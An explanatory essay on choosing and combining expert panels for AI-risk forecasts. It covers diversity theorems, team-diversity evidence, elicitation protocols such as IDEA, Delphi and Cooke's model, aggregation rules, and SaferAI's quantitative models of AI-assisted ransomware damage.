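More diversity does not always make a group more accurate. If the person who said 20 says 0 instead, diversity rises from 466.7 to 688.9, but the group's error nearly triples, to 277.8. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) proves the identity as a case of Pythagoras's theorem and makes the general objection that changing a forecast changes both individual error and diversity, so we can't raise diversity and assume that individual error stays the same.

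The identity also holds for probabilities, with the Brier score as the error. But on a single yes-or-no question, the average cannot beat the best member, because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so everyone errs in the same direction. The average can beat the best member over many questions, when different people are best on different ones. A panel that answers only one question about catastrophe therefore gains less from averaging than the example with 10, 20 and 60 suggests.

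### The Hong and Page theorem

Proposals such as a treaty and a tax can't be averaged, but Scott Page argues in *Making the Difference* that mixed groups also solve problems well because people can combine their tools. The famous formal version of this argument is Lu Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, people have presented the work to NASA and used it in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces.

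In the model, a solver is a rule that takes any candidate solution and either improves it or leaves it alone. The theorem assumes that:

- everyone values the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is the best;
- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and a second try by the same solver changes nothing;
- every solver, including the best one, fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point;
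- whenever the group has something short of the best solution, someone in the pool can change it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others;
- solvers work in relay, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can go further.

The theorem applies to solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. It states that, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁, with N₁ no larger than N, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the N₁ individually best solvers out of N drawn.

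In a small example from Romaniega, four solutions are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Ann (the names are added here) can turn the first into the second and the third into the fourth, but she can't improve the second. Bob can only turn the second into the third. If every starting point is equally likely, Ann averages 0.75 and Bob about 0.69. Ann and Bob together always reach the best solution, while a team of ten copies of Ann still gets stuck on the second.

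The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem contains nothing beyond what its assumptions already guarantee, which is that the whole pool succeeds and the best solver alone sometimes fails. She illustrates the proof by rolling a die to draw solvers from a pool of six. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a "random" group that includes all six. Ten thousand rolls produce so many copies of the best solver that the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. The random group wins because it contains the best solver and others who can help. This gives no guidance to an employer choosing among real applicants, who can't be cloned. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as originally stated, because it needs the extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

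Hong and Page had supported the theorem with a computer experiment. Each solver searched for the highest of 2,000 numbers by jumping ahead in three fixed step sizes, and ten solvers chosen at random beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result, then built groups whose step sizes differed as much as possible. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which is hard to explain if the random groups did well because they were diverse. She attributes their success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve searches.

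*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem against Thompson. It calls her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and attributes them to a misunderstanding of how social scientists use mathematics, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. Romaniega sides with Thompson and proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". It assumes that one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, and that the group stops when two members keep undoing each other's changes. The conclusion follows from the assumptions about as directly as it does in the original theorem, which supports the suspicion that neither theorem tells us much about real teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models can't show when.

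The critics seem to be right about the theorem, but its modest core is still useful for choosing a panel. A second person helps most where the best person gets stuck, so it helps to ask what the strongest candidate doesn't know before inviting someone else with the same background. For AI policy, the assumption most likely to fail is that everyone recognises an improvement when they see one. A limit on training runs may look like progress to a safety researcher and a step backwards to an economist, in which case they can't keep building on each other's solutions.

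How much diversity matters probably depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, summarises earlier research as finding that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, and ability matters more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. A panel might therefore average many people's estimates of deaths from AI-assisted attacks, but ask only the two or three people who know the hardware whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run.

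Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, used a computer model to study how to arrange people in a group. It worked best to mix people of different ability but, in the long run, to keep people with similar knowledge next to one another, because this preserved variety in the group as a whole. Although this was not an experiment with people, it suggests letting the economists and the engineers work out their own views before they meet, which also fits the conditions for the averaging argument.

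### What studies of real teams have found

Psychologists and management researchers have studied diverse teams for decades, and the results fully support neither enthusiasts nor critics. Reinert et al., in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, describe how differences can divide a team into camps that get on badly but can also bring in a wider range of information.

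The newest large meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), combined 2,638 results from 615 reports found through searches in 13 languages. The average correlation with team performance was 0.042 for job-related diversity (mainly differences in function and length of service), 0.020 for what the researchers call cognitive diversity (mostly differences in level of education and degree subject), and 0.014 for demographic diversity. All three were significantly different from zero but far below 0.1, the smallest correlation the researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about. A correlation of 0.042 means that a team with more job-related diversity than the typical team has about a 51 percent chance of outperforming it.

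The effects were somewhat larger in work like an AI panel's. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.056 when the outcome was creativity or innovation, compared with 0.020 for other teams and outcomes. Results for job-related and cognitive diversity were also better when tasks were more complex, but results for demographic diversity were not.

Older meta-analyses found a larger difference between the two kinds of diversity. Wallrich and colleagues report that one on innovation from 2009 found 0.15 for job-relevant diversity and −0.13 for differences in background, and that one from 2012 found 0.05 and −0.02. *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration* still concludes that task-related diversity helps scientific teams and demographic diversity doesn't, and it warns that very mixed research teams struggle to find a common vocabulary.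 *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, a review of short-lived teams, lists meta-analyses with correlations from −0.06 to 0.04 for age and from −0.06 to −0.01 for gender. The new demographic figure may be slightly too high, since Wallrich and colleagues found only about a third of the published significant negative results they expected.

Correlations vary widely around these averages. For job-related diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the middle 80 percent of true correlations run from −0.15 to 0.23, and none of the features they tested explained much of that range. Two studies of ethnic diversity in US federal agencies reached opposite conclusions. Most of the evidence is also observational, so a positive correlation may arise because successful companies find it easier to hire different kinds of people. In a 2017 experiment by Hoogendoorn and colleagues, students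 set up real companies, and teams with mixed cognitive ability outperformed more uniform ones, whatever their average ability.

None of this evidence comes from forecasting panels. Nearly half of the results came from management teams, whose members work together for years and have time to form camps, whereas a panel may meet for two days and combine estimates that people gave in private. The studies also compare teams that all had roughly the skills they needed. The correlation of 0.042 therefore suggests that adding a tenth discipline to a panel that already has nine would help little, but it doesn't justify leaving out a skill the panel needs. A panel on hospital attacks, for example, still needs someone who has run a hospital's computer systems. The evidence gives little reason to expect demographic diversity to make forecasts more accurate or to do serious harm, so a sponsor can choose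 a representative panel for reasons of fairness or public trust.

### How far the professions disagree about AI

If professions differed widely in their views on the future of AI, a panel could get a good spread of views by inviting one or two people from each. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues tested whether they do. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the published results combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts", which hides any difference between the two groups.

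| Question | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US growth, 2025–29 (median) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual US growth, 2045–49 (median) | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual US growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid (median) | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid (median) | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
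| Support for worker retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Support for a federal job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The groups' median growth forecasts for the next few years are almost identical. For 25 years ahead, assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts' median is nearly two percentage points higher than the economists', but no group's median came close to the 30 percent annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

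Differences within the groups were larger than differences between them. For growth in 2025–29 under rapid progress, the four groups' medians ranged from 3.3 to 3.7 percent, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. AI experts disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, with the middle half of their answers ranging from about 17 to 60 percent.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the total spread in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 by source. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth at a given speed of AI progress, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about the effects of AI progress accounted for about 40 percent of the spread, and disagreement about its speed for 0.2 percent. These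 results contradict the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

The finding is persuasive but probably somewhat overstated. Each scenario combined research, coding, robotics and other abilities, so two economists could both assume "rapid" progress while picturing AI with quite different abilities. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written reasons showed that most people pictured the scenarios similarly.

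The Forecasting Research Institute also found few significant differences between types of expert in LEAP. It compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists two groups at a time on the early questions, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Most of the groups had only around 70 members, so the comparisons could easily have missed modest differences, but they should have detected large ones. Superforecasters differed more from the experts, predicting less progress in 26 percent of comparisons and more in only 4 percent.

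A job title is a poor guide to what someone will forecast. An organiser who wants a range of estimates should look for economists who disagree with one another, and engineers who do too. Reading their work or asking for a rough estimate before sending invitations would show who disagrees. Professional background seems to matter more for proposals. Economists and the public gave similar forecasts for the economy, yet the public was four times as likely to support a job guarantee. A panel of economists would probably drop that idea early, and readers of its report might never learn that most of the public supported it.

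### Who accepts the invitation

Organisers choose whom to invite, but the panel consists of the people who accept. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Among superforecasters, 38 of 54 completed it.

The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, and a larger share were men. About 35 percent were based in North America, compared with 55 percent of those invited, and 63 percent had never published in one of the five leading journals, compared with 44 percent of those invited. The researchers invited everyone who met their criteria for a group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of them took part. When the researchers gave more weight to economists from underrepresented experience levels and continents,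 the main results barely changed.

That is reassuring about age and geography, but it can't correct for differences in opinion, because nobody knows what the people who declined think. Suppose 20 percent of the invited experts expect AI to transform the economy, and 5 percent of them accept because the subject seems urgent, while only 2.5 percent of the others do. The overall response rate is then 3 percent, as in the real survey, but a third of the panel expects a transformation. Weighting by age or continent wouldn't correct this if the two groups had the same mix of ages and continents. A partial remedy is to ask people who decline a single question, such as their rough estimate of the main probability, which takes a minute and gives some idea of which way the panel leans.

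Open calls for volunteers make the problem worse, because people with a strong view or something to promote are the most likely to respond. Volunteers can still be useful for suggesting proposals, where an unusual idea does little harm. For a combined probability, it is safer to list qualified people first and invite a random sample of them, as Karger and colleagues did for AI company staff and for some of the economists.

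They recruited their superforecasters "through our existing connections". This is understandable, since there are few superforecasters and the researchers know many of them. But the Forecasting Research Institute was involved in several of the main studies of AI forecasts, including LEAP, and if the same people keep taking part, agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Asking each participant to recommend a friend creates the same problem. People in one social circle tend to share assumptions, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

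Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 worked for five leading AI companies. Excluding such people would lose knowledge that nobody else has. It is better to rely on them heavily for facts, then publish the combined estimate with and without their numbers so readers can see whether those numbers change it. For panels judging a particular company's model, Jackson and colleagues favour a stricter approach. They argue that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it, and that research should look at assigning evaluators at random. Funders also have interests. Karger and colleagues disclose on the first page of their survey that it was funded by a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a good deal of research on AI risk.

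### How many people, and what to do when nobody knows enough

Adding people helps less than one might expect. Suppose every panellist's forecasts have an average squared error of 400, and that the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ. If nobody is consistently too high or too low, the expected squared error of the average of n people is

400 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, the expected error is 176 for five people, 134 for twenty and 123 for a hundred, and no number of people could bring it below 120. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 would get to 112, lower than a panel of any size from the more similar group. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the true correlation between AI experts' errors. But they suggest that after the first fifteen or twenty people, an organiser would do better to find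 someone with different sources of information than five more people of the same kind.

Writing proposals calls for fewer people. *The more the merrier?* (2018) concluded that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right, and policy on advanced AI is such a problem. This is another reason to split a panel of twenty into small groups to write proposals.

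The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates of AI risk need people who know both AI and the field where the harm would happen, but hardly anyone does. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as practical knowledge of AI spreads. Until then, an organiser can pair an AI expert with an expert in the field. For the hospital question, a hospital security manager and a researcher who tests AI models could go through an attack step by step, with the researcher explaining what a model could do at each point and the manager explaining what would stop it. They should then write down separate estimates, so that the panel doesn't count one shared opinion twice. People in larger meetings often fail to mention what only they know, and pairing also reduces this problem.

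## Collecting and combining private judgements

A panel's organiser needs to collect members' estimates before they start influencing one another, and later needs a rule for combining the estimates. On questions about rare disasters, the choice of rule can change the published figure more than the panel's discussion does.

### The IDEA protocol

The ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues in Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, which *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) describes. Panellists first research the question alone, using any sources they like, and submit an estimate with their reasons. A facilitator then shows the results under code names, and the panellists discuss them without having to agree. Each panellist then makes a second private estimate, which replaces the first, and the analysts combine the second estimates,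 usually by taking a plain average.

For a quantity, each estimate has four parts. If the question is how many hospitals in a country will cancel operations next year because of ransomware, panellists answer:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

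People give the extremes first so that they consider evidence in both directions before settling on a best guess. The fourth question asks how confident they are that their range contains the truth. In the older format the analyst fixes the confidence level, for instance by asking for an 80 percent range, and people tend to give ranges that are much too narrow. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues tested the four-question format on groups of 21, 24 and 34 specialists in public health and ecology (*Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts*, 2010). Ranges that should have contained the truth 80 percent of the time did so 68 percent of the time. The specialists were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies, and the two groups that allowed a direct comparison did better with four questions than with three.

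Because panellists choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to put their ranges on a common scale before combining them. The usual method stretches each side of the range in proportion:

lower bound = best − (best − lowest) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

upper bound = best + (highest − best) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

If someone answers 4, 30, 10 and 60 percent, the formula places each end of the range 1.5 times (90/60) as far from the best guess of 10, which gives a 90 percent range of 1 to 40. If this person's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the right factor would be nearly 2, so the formula gives panellists who report low confidence ranges that are too narrow. It can also make the lower end of a range for the number of hospitals negative, in which case the analyst has to raise it to zero.

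### Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke

Classic Delphi keeps panellists apart throughout, often for three or more rounds, and the result is usually the median of the last round. Nobody can dominate by talking, but a panellist who has misread the question may not find out until the next questionnaire. IDEA allows live conversation and stops after two estimates, which leaves less time for people to drift towards the middle without a substantive reason.

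The Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also starts with private judgements but ends with a single probability distribution that the whole group accepts. Experts who disagree can rarely sincerely accept one distribution as their own view, so the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. An economist who puts a risk at 1 percent and an engineer who puts it at 20 percent can both accept that such an observer would take both estimates seriously. The facilitator draws a curve, reads out what it implies (say, a one in ten chance of more than 40 hospitals) and adjusts it until the group is content.

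Agreeing on a joint estimate lets the group give less weight to an argument that discussion showed to be weak, whereas an average still gives full weight to the estimate of the person who made the argument, unless that person revises it. But the social pressure that private estimates are meant to prevent can return at the end, when a tired group wants to agree and one person still disagrees.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, took the opposite approach. In his classical model the analyst weights experts by how well they do on test questions from their own field, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn and the experts don't know. For each question an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth should land in them 5, 45, 45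 and 5 percent of the time. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the ideal shares are p₁ to p₄, the mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst finds by comparing 2NI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The weight is the two scores multiplied together, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

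On a set of ten questions, an expert scores about 0.83 for calibration if one true answer falls below their range, one falls above it and four fall in each of the two middle bins. An expert with three below, three above and two in each middle bin scores about 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets roughly 460 times the weight of the second. If the second expert's information score were twice as high, the ratio would still be about 230. In practice, a few experts often get nearly all the weight, and sometimes a single expert does.

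*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found that experts' rankings of one another were a poor guide to who answered best, although the experts agreed fairly well on those rankings. This is evidence against weighting people by reputation, even if doing so might save an organiser trouble.

### Five estimates and three answers

Suppose five panellists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 40 percent. The simplest rule is the mean:

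mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 66.1 / 5 = 13.2 percent

The median is the middle estimate, 5 percent. A third rule averages on the scale of odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.25. The analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

G = [ p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ) ]^(1/n) = 0.0389

probability = G / (1 + G) = 3.7 percent

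The same five people have now produced three answers, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. The table shows how each answer changes when the panel changes slightly.

| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| The lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 13.2% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| The highest estimate rises from 40% to 80% | 21.2% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
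| The person who said 5% drops out | 15.3% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| Discussion halves the two highest estimates | 7.2% | 5.0% | 2.6% |

In the last row, a very successful discussion leads the two most worried people to halve their estimates, which lowers the mean by 6 percentage points. Replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds lowers the figure by 9.5 points without anyone changing their mind. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore determine the headline figure, even unintentionally. Analysts should specify the rule in the plan before collecting any estimates, and should include the individual estimates in the report so that readers can apply another rule.

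The mean is the right choice if the analyst thinks one of the panellists has the correct picture but has no idea which. It also suits a decision that depends on expected losses. If the catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars and each of the five views deserves equal credence, the expected cost is $132 billion, nearly all of it from the two highest estimates. One alarmist can therefore move the mean a long way, while it hardly changes if a sceptic says one in a billion instead of one in a thousand.

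The median protects against typing errors and misread questions. It ignores how far the extreme answers are from the rest, which helps when those answers are careless but hurts when they are well informed. It is also less stable when a panel splits into two camps. In the table, it doubles because one moderate person dropped out.

The case for taking the geometric mean of odds is that people seem to judge small probabilities by ratios. The mean of probabilities treats the gap between 0.1 and 1 percent as less than one point, which loses the tenfold difference. If panellists all have roughly the same evidence and each reads it with some random error on the ratio scale, the errors tend to cancel under the geometric mean. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the forecasts are combined before or after an update. If the panel learns something that multiplies everyone's odds by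 ten, the group figure becomes 28 percent either way. With the mean of probabilities, it becomes 60 percent if the analyst updates the combined figure and 41 percent if the panellists update first. A defender of the mean can reply that the news should also shift weight towards the panellists who expected it, which brings the 41 percent up to 60, but few panels reweight people in this way.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers, much as the ordinary mean is sensitive to very high ones. One person who confidently gives a tiny probability can pull the whole group's estimate down, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. This matters for catastrophes, because hardly anyone has evidence that could distinguish one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand.

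Some forecasting teams also push the combined odds further from even. They reason that each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, so the group's combined knowledge justifies a more extreme forecast. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a rule of this kind on more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common alternatives. Squaring the combined odds in the example would turn 3.7 percent into 0.15 percent, but there is no good reason to do that here because nobody can tune the adjustment on AI catastrophes. The researchers could learn how far to push the odds because their geopolitical questions were settled within months.

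The same issue arises with ranges. If one panellist's range is 1 to 3 and another's is 7 to 9, averaging the endpoints gives 4 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Mixing their two distributions gives a range of about 1 to 9 with a gap in the middle, which represents their disagreement much more accurately.

### How the methods do when the answers are known

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from ecology, engineering, public health and laboratory quizzes. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of people's independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. The review found no consistent advantage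 over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, who had little expertise to share. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw one another's reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only the group's numbers, but their changes were more often improvements. The time saved by dropping written reasons is therefore probably not worth the loss in accuracy.

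The clearest test of IDEA is the natural resource study *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Victoria Hemming, Anca Hanea and their colleagues randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which worked remotely and predicted 14 quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates almost always outperformed individuals, and discussion improved them further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol's use in the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters, where estimates also generally improved after discussion. However, all eight reef groups used the full protocol, so that study can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of thinking about the question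 twice.

Cooke's model has the largest body of data, because every study that uses it produces test answers. Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result, but that test favours performance weights. Colson and Cooke therefore repeatedly split each study's test questions, set the weights on 80 percent and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

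The measure behind this result multiplies calibration by information. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had about 75 percent of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones. They still scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, meaning their ranges were narrower. An engineer choosing between two designs may well want that trade. But a government preparing for a disaster has more reason to worry about a range that leaves out the truth, so for that purpose the same data give some support to equal weights.

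Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, left out one test question at a time in 14 studies and found no clear advantage for performance weights on the omitted questions. Cooke answered that this procedure is biased against his method. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that success on test questions carries over to the questions of real interest, because those usually lack data. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) replied to part of this in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers to each question among its members and showed that luck could not produce the differences in performance they had observed. So some experts are better than others, at least on questions that resemble one another, but it is less certain that an organiser can find them with ten questions.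 Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, found that adding Cooke's weights to IDEA could improve the results but was not guaranteed to.

The Sheffield framework has had fewer tests, partly because each elicitation produces only one group answer per question. *A comparison of prior elicitation aggregation using the classical method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2021) found that the framework did better than both equal weights and Cooke's model, which is promising but comes from one group of experts and a single clinical trial.

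Together, these studies provide good evidence for collecting estimates privately, exchanging reasons and using some form of averaging, but weaker evidence for any particular named procedure.

### The cyber-risk models of December 2025

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made the fullest use of IDEA for AI risk. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how much AI adds to the damage from each. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the rest.

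The human panel's case was a gang of about ten people, with around $1 million in resources, that extorts companies with 75 to 250 employees by stealing and encrypting their data. Before anyone considered AI, the researchers estimated the yearly damage without it:

gangs × attacks per gang × chance of success × damage per success

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4 percent chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. The gang has to get in (60%), run its code (50%), gain higher privileges (70%), move through the network (65%) and encrypt the data (80%), along with several steps that rarely fail. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. Ransom adds an average of $165,000, because only around 30 percent of victims pay.

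As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the gangs' implied ransom income to everyone they think works in the trade. This gave $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that one analytics company reported for 2024. The similarity is reassuring, although the estimated size of the trade rested on a string of assumptions. The $102 million figure is also a product of best guesses, which tend to be too low for lopsided quantities. For example, the number of gangs has a best guess of 10 and a 90 percent range of 1 to 40. Even if 1 and 40 are treated as the absolute limits, the researchers' formula for an average, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6, gives 13.5. Their full simulation avoids this problem by using whole distributions.

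An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested whether such reviews catch mistakes. They secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. Other projects should repeat this test, since it is easy to copy and one reviewer is a very small sample.

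To bring AI into the estimates, the researchers described a system's capability using tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards). The experts imagined an AI for which a given task was the hardest it could reliably solve, meaning that it succeeded more than nine times out of ten, did all the easier tasks too, and mostly failed on harder ones. They then estimated, for example, how likely a gang using that AI would be to get into a company's network. These estimates can be reused when a new model comes out, because the analyst can check which tasks it solves and look up the corresponding risk. But once models can solve the hardest task on the list, the method can't distinguish between them.

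The benchmarks are a poor match for some parts of an attack. Experts had to estimate the chance that a victim pays by reasoning from cryptography puzzles, and many found this hard. Language models' skills used to improve together, so a model that was good at programming was also good at negotiating, but some panellists thought newer training methods had weakened this link.

#### What the panel had to do

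Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest value, a confidence level and a written reason. Two rounds brought the total to as many as 400 numbers per person. The researchers had already shortened the list by leaving out steps that succeed at least 85 percent of the time without AI. Even so, Murray and colleagues estimated that a single risk model required up to a month of part-time work. They approached 43 experts, and nine accepted.

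Some answers look like the result of fatigue. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of their estimate for attacks without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability on one factor. Either could be a considered opinion, but a short automatic query (such as "your estimate is below the baseline; is that what you meant?") would have settled whether the expert meant it.

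Between the rounds, superforecasters ran an online workshop where the experts questioned one another's reasons. Some argued that AI would make little difference to the number of gangs because the real obstacle to joining the business is being accepted by other criminals. LockBit, once a leading ransomware group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. Others expected newcomers to work alone using old ransomware code. The counterargument was that victims are less likely to take an unknown gang seriously. The panel largely agreed that AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help attackers break in, while AI able to solve the harder ones could make success almost certain. Exchanges like these are arguably more useful than the final numbers because they identify facts that people could check.

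#### What came out

Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability, unlike the number of gangs, cannot exceed 100 percent.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew that most colleagues disagreed. The correlation between distance and width varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. This measures deference as much as calibration, because an expert who was confident and right but far from the group would score badly.

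To combine the estimates, the researchers picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Each of the nine experts was equally likely to be picked, so this applies the mean from the earlier example to whole distributions. This method is better than averaging each factor separately, because it keeps each expert's answers together and so combines complete views. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four parts of the damage formula and another thinks it changes nothing. The first expects damage to rise 16-fold, so the average of the two is 8.5 times the baseline. Averaging each part separately gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 times the baseline, based on a set of values that neither expert believes.

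Averaging also lets the most worried experts dominate. In the nine-person human panel's results, at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the headline figure, which was the average increase in damage. The median would have been noticeably lower. The average is still the right number for an insurer, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what these experts typically expect. The human panel's average was also far higher than that of the simulated experts, in places by more than a factor of ten.

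Real AI systems were hard to place on the scale because they can fail easier tasks while solving harder ones. The best system with published BountyBench results had solved five tasks, which were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st on the researchers' difficulty list of 47. The researchers added up these ranks to get 113, then calculated that an AI solving the tasks in order would reach the same total at task 14. The human experts hadn't given estimates for that task, so the researchers used the nearest easier one that had them, a flaw in a program called LibreChat, which they describe as 13th. But in their table, the LibreChat task that the experts saw is 16th. If the table is right, the nearest easier task with expert estimates was the one ranked 3rd, and the human estimate for the AI of 2025 is probably too high.

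Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They hope that publishing numbers will let others identify the specific ones they dispute. The LibreChat task is a small example of how this can work.

### What could serve as test questions for AI risk

The cyber panel did simple calibration exercises, but the analysts weighted everyone equally regardless of their results. To use Cooke's model, or to find out whether a panel deserves any trust, an organiser needs questions that require the same kind of judgement as the real ones and have answers the panel doesn't know.

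Trials of how much AI helps people are the most direct source of evidence. In such a trial, some novices attempt a hacking task with an AI system and others without it, and the difference in their results is nearly the same quantity the cyber panel was estimating. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before the results of such trials are released. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest comparing trial results with a model's estimates before adding those results to the model. However, the volunteers aren't criminals, and a trial can only test existing AI.

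Records of real attacks give more direct evidence of harm. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which Murray and colleagues think should be large enough for security companies to notice. The cause of such a rise will be hard to identify, since AI, defences and trends in crime all change at once. Jackson and colleagues add that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that the common databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. They also expect it to become harder to find attacks that didn't involve AI, which are needed for comparison.

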